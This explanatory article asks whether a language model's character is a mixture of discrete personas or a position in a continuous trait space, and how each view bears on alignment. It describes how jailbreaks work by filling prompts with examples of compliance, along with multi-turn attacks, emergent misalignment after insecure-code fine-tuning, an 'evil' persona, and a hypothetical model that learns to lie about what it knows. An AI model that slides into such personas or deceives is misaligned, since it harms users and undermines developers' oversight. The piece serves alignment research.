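# How alignment would differ if a language model's character is one of several discrete personas or a point in a continuous trait space

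## What does it mean for a model's character to be discrete or continuous?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and appear to their users to have a recognisable character, which is polite, well informed, and willing to help with all but a few things. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and much of it now consists of shaping that character and keeping it stable.

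Researchers picture a model's character in two ways. It may be one of several distinct characters the model can produce, the one that training has made the default. Or it may be a position in a continuous space of traits, as a colour is a position in a space of hue and brightness. In that case, training moved the model to one position, and other influences can move it away. The two views have different implications for how durable safety training is and how people might break it.

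### How a chat model gets its character

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, web pages, forum threads and computer code. Developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, until it predicts well. The result is a base model, which only continues documents. If given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, mostly by making the replies developers want more likely and the ones they don't want less likely.

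To predict human writing well, a language model needs some understanding of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to track what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. A persona is a character, like David or Linda, whose traits the model represents and whose voice it can write in.

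In the online discussion *What is a good mathematical framing for 'personas'?*, one participant proposed counting every meaningfully distinct process that generates text in the training data as a persona. "Wikipedia article" would then be a persona, even though it isn't a person. Another participant liked this as a working definition but warned that a variable that explains where a document came from may not be the same as an attribute that shapes a model's goals and values.

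Researchers got base models to act roughly like assistants by placing sample conversations before the user's question (one early version used fourteen) and letting the model continue the script. Post-training makes this role permanent, and the resulting default character is the Assistant persona. Philosophers dispute whether the model then has the persona's mental states, simulates the persona, or generates a fictional character, the view that *Fictionalism about Personas* defends. Whether personas are discrete is a separate question that arises on any of these views.

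### Two advisers or one dial

Suppose a model has learned just two personas, a careful financial adviser and a reckless one, and a user asks whether to put their savings into a single company's shares. The model can give one of three replies: spread the money around, put half in, or put all of it in. The careful adviser gives these replies with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the reckless adviser gives them with probabilities of 2%, 8% and 90%.

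On the mixture picture the model holds both advisers, each with a weight, and its replies follow the weighted sum of theirs:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, p_k(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is a possible reply. Each persona $k$ is one component of the mixture, with its own distribution $p_k$ over replies and a weight $w_k(x)$ that depends on the text. If post-training has given the careful adviser a weight of 0.9, the model recommends spreading the money 81.2% of the time (0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.02) and going all in 10.8% of the time.

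The weights change as text comes in, according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

$$w_k(x) = \frac{w_k\, p_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(x)}$$

Each persona's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability that this persona would have produced the text, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. Suppose the conversation already contains an answer to a similar question, and that answer was to go all in. The reckless adviser was 45 times as likely to write that (90% against 2%), so the odds shift from 9 to 1 for the careful adviser to 5 to 1 for the reckless one. The chance that the next reply is "all of it" rises from about 11% to about 75%. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, are often easier to work with because independent pieces of evidence can then be added together. The log-odds for the careful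 adviser start at 2.2, and the one reckless answer lowers them by 3.8.

This idea dates to at least March 2023, when Cleo Nardo wrote in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that training fixes a prior over the processes a model can simulate and that the prompt updates this prior in a roughly Bayesian way. The idea also offers an explanation for one kind of jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what developers used post-training to prevent. An attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests, which Marks and colleagues interpret as giving the model overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything.

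Now take away the two advisers and give the model a single adviser with a dial of caution. On the trait-space picture the replies depend on where the dial stands. A real model would have many dials, so the setting is a vector of traits $z$:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, z), \qquad z = z_0 + \Delta_{\text{training}} + \Delta_{\text{context}}(x)$$

Pretraining leaves the model at some starting point $z_0$, post-training moves it, and the conversation moves it again. An earlier answer in which the adviser risked everything would move the model some way towards recklessness, and the model would generate its next reply from that new point.

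The two pictures differ in the middle of the range. With the dial set halfway, the model is a moderate adviser whose most likely reply is to put half in. No mixture of the two advisers can behave this way, because both give that reply 8% of the time, and so does the model, whatever the weights. With even weights, the model sounds careful on some occasions and reckless on others, and is rarely moderate.

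Trait vectors give researchers a way to measure a model's traits on a continuous scale. Researchers find them in the model's activations, its internal numerical state while it processes text. Lu and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), started from a list of 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". For each trait, a strong model wrote pairs of instructions, one to encourage the trait and one to suppress it. The researchers collected replies under both, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait, and kept the traits for which the instructions made a large difference. They then averaged the activations over each set of replies and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space, and the model's position along it serves as a measure of the trait.

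Such directions do not prove the trait-space picture. The same subtraction would produce a direction even in a model that contained only our two advisers, and it would point from the reckless cluster to the careful one. Steering does not prove the picture either. It changes a model's behaviour by altering activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, which resembles adjusting a continuous trait. But *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes steering in Bayesian terms. On that account, examples in the prompt reweight the model's latent concepts according to how well each concept predicts them, while steering changes the concepts' prior probabilities.

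In fact one formula covers both pictures. *R²A* (2026), a paper on fitting a model's persona to its task, writes behaviour as an integral over a persona state. Without the term for outside instructions, it comes to this:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int q(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)\, dz$$

The factor $q$ describes the "selection" of a persona state, and the other factor describes its "realization" in text. These are different functions, but the network need not have a separate module for each. In the mixture picture, $q$ has a few narrow peaks whose heights change with context, while in the trait-space picture it has one narrow peak whose position changes. A single wide peak is also possible, and would mean that the model's caution varies from one reply to the next without falling into distinct types.

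So the disagreement is about the shape of $q$. A table of replies to one question can't determine that shape, or even which components $q$ has. If we replaced the two advisers with two blends, one 95% careful and the other 95% reckless, we could choose weights that give the same answers about the savings. Anyone who holds that a model contains discrete personas therefore needs another reason for counting these personas and not others. An obvious possible reason is that each one stays in character across many unrelated questions.

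### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the persona selection model in February 2026. They don't claim the idea is original, and they list forerunners going back to 2022, when the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators of many characters.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chat model maintains a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far, and refines it as the conversation continues, rather than settling on one role in advance. The paper compares this to a game of twenty questions. If you ask a chat model to think of an object, question it and then give up, it will name an object that fits all its answers. If you regenerate that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which could not happen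 if it had picked one at the start. The paper takes no stance on whether the characters exist as separate items inside the network.

In the formal statement of the persona selection model, pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, including hypotheses about whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training updates this distribution, with each training example serving as evidence that adds weight to hypotheses that predicted its reply and removes weight from those that predicted the opposite. The result is still a distribution, and the context of a particular conversation conditions it further. To predict the system's behaviour, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

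This resembles the mixture formula, but it seems to commit its proponents to less. In their summary, post-training "elicits and refines" the Assistant persona. Eliciting a persona changes its weight in the mixture, while refining it changes the persona itself, which is much closer to adjusting a continuous trait. They compare the process to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different vertebrates, and they explicitly allow that the Assistant can acquire abilities no persona had in pretraining, such as using the special syntax with which Claude calls software tools.

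They also deny that the Assistant must be a single coherent persona, consistent across contexts. There is a distribution over Assistant personas, and the formal statement doesn't specify its shape. The distribution could consist of a few separate types, or it could equally have a single smooth peak around a typical Assistant, with some personas a little ruder and others a little more timid.

In a strict version of the mixture picture, fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) only reweights hypotheses that the base model already had. Marks and colleagues find this version "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence", partly because of an experiment with coin flips. They wrote a user's message in which a coin decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, stopped just before the result, and let the model finish the user's sentence.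 In the example they print, the model wrote the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The base model typically stayed near even across variants of the test, so post-training had changed text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. One explanation they consider is that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. This would follow naturally if all the characters shared an adjustable trait setting, but not if fine-tuning only reweighted hypotheses about the Assistant.

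*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) takes the mixture more literally. It describes today's assistant as a random mix of personas inherited from pretraining and proposes replacing it with one well-defined persona. A generator guided by a written constitution produces short first-person reflections on ordinary documents in the desired persona's voice. The developers insert these into the pretraining text, each after a special marker that later introduces the assistant in conversation. Post-training then only has to attach the assistant to this existing persona, a step called persona binding. The plan makes most sense if personas are distinct units that training can select as a whole.

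### Hybrids

In a reply to the persona selection post, one reader suggested a way to combine the discrete and continuous pictures. The reader proposed that pretraining arranges the processes that generate text in a space with a metric and a measure. The metric is how far apart two processes are for the training algorithm, and the measure is how simple or common each process is. Fine-tuning involves as little learning as possible, so it ends at a process that fits the new data, lies nearby and has a large measure. The reader's example is an imaginary AI called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach. If developers train a model on many documents about John and then fine-tune it to like the beach, it should also come to like football and Renaissance art.

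For the advisers, this means caution can take any value, but some values are more likely than others. Perhaps financial writing contains many prudent professionals, many gamblers and few people in between, so the distribution of caution has two peaks. If the peaks are tall and narrow with almost nothing between them, the model behaves like a mixture of personas. If they are low and wide enough to merge, it behaves like a continuous trait space. On this view, discreteness is a matter of degree and needn't be the same for every trait. Caution might cluster around two values while talkativeness varies smoothly.

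Refinement after selection gives a different hybrid. Let the model have separate personas, and let each persona have its own adjustable traits $z_k$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, p(y \mid x, z_k)$$

Post-training can raise the careful adviser's weight, make the careful adviser more careful, or do both, and all of these look like more caution from outside. Marks and colleagues give an example of why the difference could matter. Imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer knowledgeably in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a modified Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. If it switches, no persona is lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics. An audit that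 looked for a dishonest character could therefore detect the modified Alice but not the switch.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) propose that discrete characters arise from a model's dynamics within a continuous persona space. The space contains basins of attraction, regions that the model tends to settle into and is hard to move out of. On this view, movement within a region resembles a change of mood, while crossing into another region is a change of character. They see partial evidence for three such regions: the Assistant; an "evil" persona familiar from work on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow harmful data; and a character that claims to be conscious, for which the philosopher David Chalmers proposed the name Aura.

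The argument for the Assistant's basin is that the model leaves this region only under conversational pressure. This seems weaker than it sounds, because a dial with some friction would also stay where it was until somebody pushed it. A basin ought to also draw the model back after the pushing stops, and that return would distinguish it from a stiff dial.

### Where the discreteness could lie

People who call personas discrete may be referring to the model's weights, its state during one conversation, or just its visible behavior. Personas can be discrete in one of these senses without being discrete in the others.

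Personas would be discrete in the weights if each had its own circuits. The limited evidence leans against this. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas largely share their circuits, which are modulated by a few directions in the activations. They cite work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. Under the default Assistant persona, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. Under the evil persona, it is strongly active for phishing.

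*Persona Cartography: Charting Language Model Personality* reports experiments that changed the weights of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used ten compact sets of weight changes, one to amplify and one to suppress each of the "big five" personality traits. Each set moved its own trait more than the others, though the sets weren't fully independent. Multiplying a set by a number scaled the trait up or down, reversing its sign inverted the trait, and different sets could be combined. This looks like a continuous trait space, but a mixture of personas could produce the same smooth change in a trait score if the weight changes gradually raised the reckless adviser's share from 10% to 90% and the score were averaged over many replies.

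The state within one conversation is a long list of real numbers, so it is continuous in a trivial sense, but these states could still gather in clusters. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment that bears on this. They used Qwen 3 32B, another open model, in a conversation that had drawn it into the Aura character. (Departure from the Assistant persona during a conversation, gradual or sudden, is called persona drift.) They left the text unchanged and edited only the activations that the model had stored from its own earlier turns, shifting them by roughly 15% along the Assistant Axis, a direction that measures how close the model is to its default persona. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it.

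That looks like a switch, but on twelve further questions the average score fell only from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 (fully Assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). An average of 2.1 might come from a character who is somewhat Aura-like throughout, or from a model that is usually the Assistant and occasionally entirely Aura. This is the same problem as with the two advisers, and only the spread of the individual scores could help distinguish the two possibilities.

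Discreteness is easiest to see in a model's behaviour, but probably also hardest to interpret there. A model that either refuses a request or carries it out will appear to switch even if a continuous trait has merely crossed a threshold. Behaviour can also change dramatically while the underlying persona stays the same. For this reason, Beckmann and Butlin separate shallow roles from personas. They cite Berczi and Kim's finding that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which the researchers have induced Voldemort more deeply does not.

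## What would a model do differently under each picture?

Developers often summarise a model's bad behaviour as a rate, such as harmful replies to 2% of test questions. This rate can't show whether a model contains a harmful persona, because very different models can have the same rate. To find out, we need to know which conversations the harmful replies occur in, which other traits appear with them, and what kind of text comes before them.

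### Two models that fail 2% of the time

Suppose two models each give harmful replies 2% of the time. The two-persona model, which follows the mixture picture, keeps one persona throughout each conversation. In 2% of conversations that persona is harmful and so is every reply, and in the rest it is harmless. The single-persona model always has the same character, and each reply has an independent 2% chance of being harmful.

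Over ten replies, the two-persona model has a 2% chance of giving at least one harmful reply, while the single-persona model has a chance of about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). After one harmful reply, the next is almost certainly harmful in the two-persona model, but the risk is still 2% in the single-persona model.

The figures are the same if the two-persona model starts with a weight of 2% on the harmful persona and updates by Bayes' rule instead of picking its persona in advance, because its first reply then determines which persona it plays.

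The single-persona model is the extreme case of the trait-space picture where the model's position is the same in every conversation and never moves. If the risk of a harmful reply instead varies smoothly between conversations, harmful replies can cluster without any harmful persona. Suppose this risk averages 2% per reply, with a standard deviation of 4% between conversations, so that most conversations are nearly safe and a few are much riskier. If the risks follow a beta distribution (a standard choice for probabilities), about 14% of ten-reply conversations contain a harmful reply. After one harmful reply, the risk of another is 10%, because the conversation is probably one of the riskier ones.

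### Every model is a mixture on paper

Someone could still insist that the single-persona model contains a harmful persona. Sort its possible first replies into harmful and harmless ones, and this equation holds exactly:

$$p(y) = 0.02\,p_{\text{harmful}}(y) + 0.98\,p_{\text{harmless}}(y)$$

Here $p_{\text{harmful}}$ is the model's own distribution over replies, restricted to the harmful ones. The same construction works for any model and any way of sorting replies. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that one can always write a language model as a weighted sum of components, for instance one for each source of training text, and then divide the components into a well-behaved group and an ill-behaved group.

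The mixture formula therefore has no content until we restrict what counts as a component. In its second reply, the "harmful persona" we extracted from the single-persona model is harmful 2% of the time, the same as its harmless counterpart. Wolf and colleagues exclude such cases with two conditions. The ill-behaved component must stay ill-behaved after any prompt. It must also remain distinguishable, meaning that however much it has already written, its next sentence must on average raise the log-odds that it is the writer by at least a fixed amount.

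They estimate this amount at about 20 for agreeableness in Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. A single sentence would then multiply the odds by several hundred million, which would make the components extremely distinct. But they acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract a component from a model, so they compared the chat model with a version fine-tuned to show the opposite behaviour. Two separately trained models can differ this much even if neither contains the other.

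### Five tests

If the components have to be few, distinct and stable, the two pictures lead to different expectations.

| Test | Mixture of a few personas | Simple trait space |
|---|---|---|
| Are replies within a conversation correlated? | Strongly, because one reply can reveal the persona | Only as far as traits vary between conversations or context moves them |
| Do traits change together? | Yes, in fixed packages | They can, but one trait can also move alone |
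| Are there intermediate characters? | No, only a changing blend of distinct types | Yes |
| How does the model respond to evidence? | The types stay the same and their shares change | The character itself changes by degrees |
| Does the path back match the path out? | Yes, if the evidence cancels | Yes, unless the space has basins |

### Correlations between replies and between traits

A standard measure of clustering is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that lies between groups:

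$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses it to check how consistently a model plays the same survey respondent when asked again. If we treat each conversation as a group, the value is 1 for the two-persona model, 0 for the single-persona model, and about 0.08 for the model whose risk varies smoothly.

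Values in between are harder to interpret, because a harmful persona might not give a harmful reply every time. If it had a weight of 4% and gave harmful replies half the time, the overall rate would again be 2%, and one harmful reply would raise the risk of another to 50%. People aren't very consistent either. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a study of Reddit posts in which 72 to 74% of the variation in traits, including measurement noise, was within individual writers.

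Harmful replies can also cluster in certain conversations because some users ask riskier questions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbots' answers, handles a similar problem by adjusting for the opening topic, the model and the length of the reply. It also compares the real order of events in each conversation with randomly shuffled orders. The same comparison would show whether harmful replies come in longer runs than chance would produce. Longer runs would mean that something changed during the conversation, whereas a high total without them would suggest that the conversation was riskier from the start.

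Some evidence suggests that successive replies depend on each other. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models that had given one harmful answer could go on to answer follow-up questions, but that some attacks that failed on the first turn succeeded on the second.

Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave two copies of a model opposing views and let them argue for ten rounds. They used the chances of moving into and out of agreement to predict the average rate of agreement in each round. Their predictions were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for a constant rate, which was bound to do badly because they only used conversations that began in disagreement. They also measured agreement from the models' activations, and this measure reversed direction in more than half of the turns while the stated positions rarely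 changed. So a character that looks stable in a model's words could still be unstable in its activations.

If a model's character is a mix of discrete personas, its traits also change together. Suppose one persona is harmful and boastful and the other is harmless and modest. If the harmful persona's weight rises from zero to 30%, the model's average on every trait, including harmfulness and boastfulness, moves 30% of the way from the harmless persona's level to the harmful persona's. In a continuous trait space, training could increase harmfulness without changing boastfulness.

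A correlation between two traits does little to distinguish the two pictures, because traits can also be correlated in a continuous space. But if the two traits can change separately, the model isn't a mixture of just two personas. It could still be a mixture of three, because each additional persona adds one more direction in which the average character can vary. This test requires separate scores for separate behaviours, as in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), rather than a single misalignment rate.

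### Looking for intermediate characters

The moderate adviser who recommends putting in half the savings is an intermediate character. To find one in a real model, researchers would have to score many replies to the same question individually. Scores that form two separate clusters would suggest two personas, while a single cluster that shifts as conditions change would suggest a continuous trait.

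In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues ran such a test on training runs instead of replies. They took a small Qwen model, reset its last layers at random in 80 different ways, and trained each copy on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the copies fell into two clusters. One stayed near 0% accuracy because it hadn't learned the answer format, and the other scored 25% or more. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error (p < 0.001 on Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the data depart from the best-fitting distribution with one hump).

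Few studies of misbehaving models report the distributions this requires. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, follows the usual procedure. It collects 150 replies to each of eight questions, and another language model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Replies that score below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence count as misaligned. According to the paper, the resulting rate of misaligned replies can't distinguish a persona-based mechanism from a general erosion of safety training. Because the replies aren't successive turns in a conversation, they also can't show whether a harmful persona would have persisted.

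*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) includes some example score distributions, from ten replies to each of 44 questions, but its main measure is again the share of replies that score below a cut-off.

Even a full distribution might reflect the judge more than the model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), two judges scored the same 100 replies from 0 to 10. GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of them a 0 or a 10, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for only 39%. A judge that favours extreme scores can produce two peaks in the scores even when the replies vary smoothly. Conversely, the procedure in *Position* averages the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge that gives 0 and 100 equal probability would record a 50 for a reply that isn't moderate.

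Experiments that tell a model to change its personality during a conversation have the same ambiguity as the Aura scores. In *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026), models that take images as well as text scored 1.0 for openness on a personality questionnaire when instructed from the start to be low in openness. They scored 2.3 when first instructed to adopt a different personality and then to be low in openness. The average of 2.3 could come from a halfway character or from a mix of extreme answers.

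When Wolf and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B Chat longer and longer passages written by the fine-tuned version, some of its replies showed the bad behaviour and others tried to avoid it. A mixture of personas would produce both kinds of reply, but so would a single character that wavered between going along and declining.

### Why a sudden change is weak evidence

A scoring cut-off can make a model's behaviour appear to change abruptly even if the model hasn't switched personas. Suppose all of a model's replies score between 32 and 34 for alignment, and a little more training lowers them to between 27 and 29. If replies below 30 count as misaligned, the misalignment rate jumps from 0% to 100%, although the replies have hardly changed.

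*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. More than 92% of the claimed cases on one large benchmark used one of two all-or-nothing measures, such as whether the output exactly matched the target. On arithmetic problems, the sudden improvement became smooth when the researchers counted how many digits were wrong. This explanation doesn't cover every case, since Zhao and colleagues' clusters still appeared under a continuous measure.

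The choice of cut-off can also change the measured size of an effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five different cut-offs to about half a million scored replies. Consistency training reduced misalignment by an average of 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40. Much of the reduction was therefore in borderline replies, and the worst replies were less affected. This could mean that the worst replies come from a separate persona, but the figures pool many training runs, so those replies may instead come from particular runs.

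Probability itself produces a second kind of apparent jump. Suppose that each piece of evidence adds the same amount $\delta$ to the log-odds of the harmful persona. After $n$ pieces, its weight is

$$w_n = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_0 + n\delta)}}$$

where $\ell_0$ is the starting log-odds. If $\ell_0$ is −6 and $\delta$ is 1, the weight is 0.2% at first, 2% after two pieces of evidence, 12% after four, 50% after six, 88% after eight and 98% after ten. The evidence accumulates at a constant pace, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve, with most of the change in the middle. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports curves of this shape in real models.

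A trait space can produce the same curve. Suppose each piece of evidence moves the model one step towards recklessness, and a reply is harmful whenever the model's recklessness plus some random noise exceeds a threshold. If the noise has a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), the probability of a harmful reply follows the formula above. The S-shape therefore fits both pictures. So does a steep rise in misbehaviour during fine-tuning, where researchers dispute whether the jumps are real. Telling the pictures apart would require checking whether the replies halfway up the curve are moderate or a mix of two extremes.

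In our example of the two advisers, if the careful adviser's weight falls from 60% to 40%, the chance of a recommendation to go all in rises moderately, from 37% to 55%. But "all of it" replaces "spread it around" as the most likely reply, so a researcher who always took the model's most probable reply would see a complete switch.

### The path back

A final test is to push a model away from its usual behaviour and then try to bring it back. In the simple mixture of two advisers, a careful answer raises the careful adviser's log-odds by as much as a reckless one lowers them, so the two cancel. They also cancel in a trait space where each answer changes the trait's value by a fixed amount. But if the space has basins, a model that has crossed into another basin needs a stronger push to return. A difference between the path out and the path back would favour a hybrid with basins over the simplest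 version of either picture.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, ran a related experiment on factual questions. A simulated user argued more and more insistently for a wrong answer, then withdrew the pressure, for example by admitting the mistake or asking the model to ignore it. Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong answer with its probability in a fresh conversation. For Mistral-7B on one set of difficult questions, the probability was still 0.66 higher after the user asked to start over. Across 14 combinations of model and question set, retractions and similar repairs restored normal behaviour in only two or three, while deleting the pressure from the conversation restored it in all 14.

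It's no surprise that deletion worked, because these models have no memory of a conversation apart from its text. The failure of the retractions doesn't demonstrate a basin, because several rounds of insistence may be stronger evidence than one apology, in which case both simple pictures would predict an incomplete return. When the researcher left the pressure in place but added trusted evidence for the right answer, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. A test of basins would first measure how far each message moves a model on its own, then check whether messages of equal and opposite strength cancel.

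## If post-training selects one persona, what happens to the others?

Suppose the careful and reckless advisers start with equal weights, and developers train the model on careful answers only. On the mixture picture, each careful answer multiplies the odds against the reckless adviser by 45, so after four of them its weight is about one in four million. The weight never reaches zero, because the reckless adviser also gives the careful answer 2% of the time. Only the reckless adviser's weight changes, so if a later prompt restores it (Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt can, under certain conditions), the reckless adviser will again recommend going all in 90% of the time.

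If a model's character is a point in a continuous trait space, post-training moves that point toward caution and leaves no separate reckless adviser behind. The full range of caution is still available, so a prompt can lower it again, but from a higher starting point. If training raises caution by three points and a prompt lowers it by four, the model ends up one point below where it began. The same prompt would have lowered the base model's caution by four points.

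Both pictures therefore allow a chat model to play pirates and villains. They disagree about whether post-training changes the pirates and villains too.

### A map of persona space

*The Assistant Axis* maps the characters that three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can play. The researchers asked each model to take on 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and hive. In each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under five sets of instructions, giving 1,200 replies. A judge model marked whether each reply played the role fully, played it partly while still admitting to being an AI, or didn't play it. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the full performances and separately over the partial ones, leaving out either group if it had fewer than ten replies. This gave 377 to 463 points per model.

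They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. (Principal components are unrelated to the components of a mixture.) The activations have thousands of dimensions, but 70% of the variance between roles lay along 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The main direction was almost the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was only 0.03 from the professional end, on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the next nine directions it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, so it was fairly ordinary in those respects. The roles most similar to it included the generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer.

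Much of this arrangement seems to exist before post-training. The researchers fed the Gemma chat model's replies to the Gemma base model and repeated the analysis. The top three directions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers also steered two base models along the Assistant Axis while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". With steering towards the Assistant, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. So the Assistant probably inherited much of its character from helpful humans in the training text and acquired its identity as an AI later.

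However, both versions of Gemma processed the same text, so the comparison shows only that they represent these characters in nearly the same way when reading. They might still write a character such as the pirate differently.

### What an average can hide

Like the trait vectors, the map would probably look continuous even if personas were discrete. Each point averages up to 1,200 replies, so a "robot" that was sometimes cold and sometimes cheerful would land between the two. The gaps between points aren't informative either, because they depend on which roles the researchers included. The researchers acknowledge that their list of roles is probably incomplete and that the Assistant may not correspond to a straight line in activation space.

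If role prompts only change the weights of a fixed set of personas, each with its own typical activations, the number of directions puts a lower bound on the number of personas. Each role's average is then a blend of the personas' averages, and blends of $K$ personas span at most $K-1$ dimensions, because each persona after the first adds at most one. Gemma would therefore need at least 5 personas and Llama at least 20 to produce the variation the researchers found. This rules out a very small set of personas in Llama, but not a large one. A large set can also fit into a few dimensions if its personas differ mainly in a few traits.

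### Reused representations

Researchers have also compared base and post-trained models at a finer level, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are each active in only a small share of text. One feature might respond to sarcasm, for example. Marks and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model typically work well on its post-trained version too. Some features that respond to sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people in ordinary text also make the Assistant behave that way when researchers add them to its activations. Post-training has evidently left in place features that can produce characters developers don't want.

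Marks and colleagues attach a caveat to this evidence. Some representations are new in post-training, and these may be harder to interpret than the reused ones. If so, researchers would mostly find reused representations.

A sarcasm feature that is reused across personas could be a component that many discrete personas share or a dimension of a continuous trait space, so reuse doesn't show that personas are discrete. Shared features do make it less plausible that post-training selects one persona and leaves the others unchanged, because training that changes a shared feature changes every persona that uses it.

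If post-training strictly selects the Assistant, it should leave the other personas unchanged, and this is often roughly what happens. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it treated the line as part of a programming notebook and completed the file, much as a base model might. But the coin-flip experiment is one exception, and they found another when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, again outside any conversation. It always changed the subject. The author of such a list isn't the Assistant, so post-training must have affected other personas too.

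Post-training may also make models worse at portraying ordinary people. According to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Newer Qwen base models were better at this than older ones, yet the gap between base and post-trained models grew. An average error can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The Assistant may keep too much weight when the model should be predicting somebody else, in which case some predictions would be typical Assistant answers and the rest would be as good as before. Or post-training may have moved all the model's characters, in which case every simulated person would be slightly like the Assistant.

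### When fine-tuning damages the other personas

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether harmful fine-tuning leaves a model's other personas intact. Such training might move the Assistant towards a darker character and preserve the other personas. It might also damage the model's ability to tell characters apart and keep them consistent, which Costa and Vicente call persona-model collapse. It could also do both.

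The study tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, each in three versions: the original chat model, one fine-tuned on code with security flaws, and a control fine-tuned on secure code. Every version played 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Ten repetitions gave 30,000 answers per version.

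Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. In GPT-4o, the share of 0s and 5s rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% in the control. Costa and Vicente also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and larger for more different ones. It averaged 2.03 bits between the original models and the insecure versions, compared with 0.57 bits for the controls.

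Two further measures separate disagreement between personas from inconsistency within them:

$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q} \mathrm{SD}_p(\mu_{pq}), \qquad R = \frac{1}{\mathrm{mean}_{p,q}(\sigma_{pq})}$$

Here $\mu_{pq}$ is persona $p$'s average answer to question $q$, $\sigma_{pq}$ is the standard deviation of its repeated answers, and $|Q|$ is the number of questions. The susceptibility $S$ is high when personas disagree, and the robustness $R$ is high when each persona answers consistently. After training on insecure code, $S$ rose by 70% on average and $R$ fell by 75%. But $R$ also fell by 60% in the controls, so fine-tuning itself, rather than the harmful content, caused much of the inconsistency.

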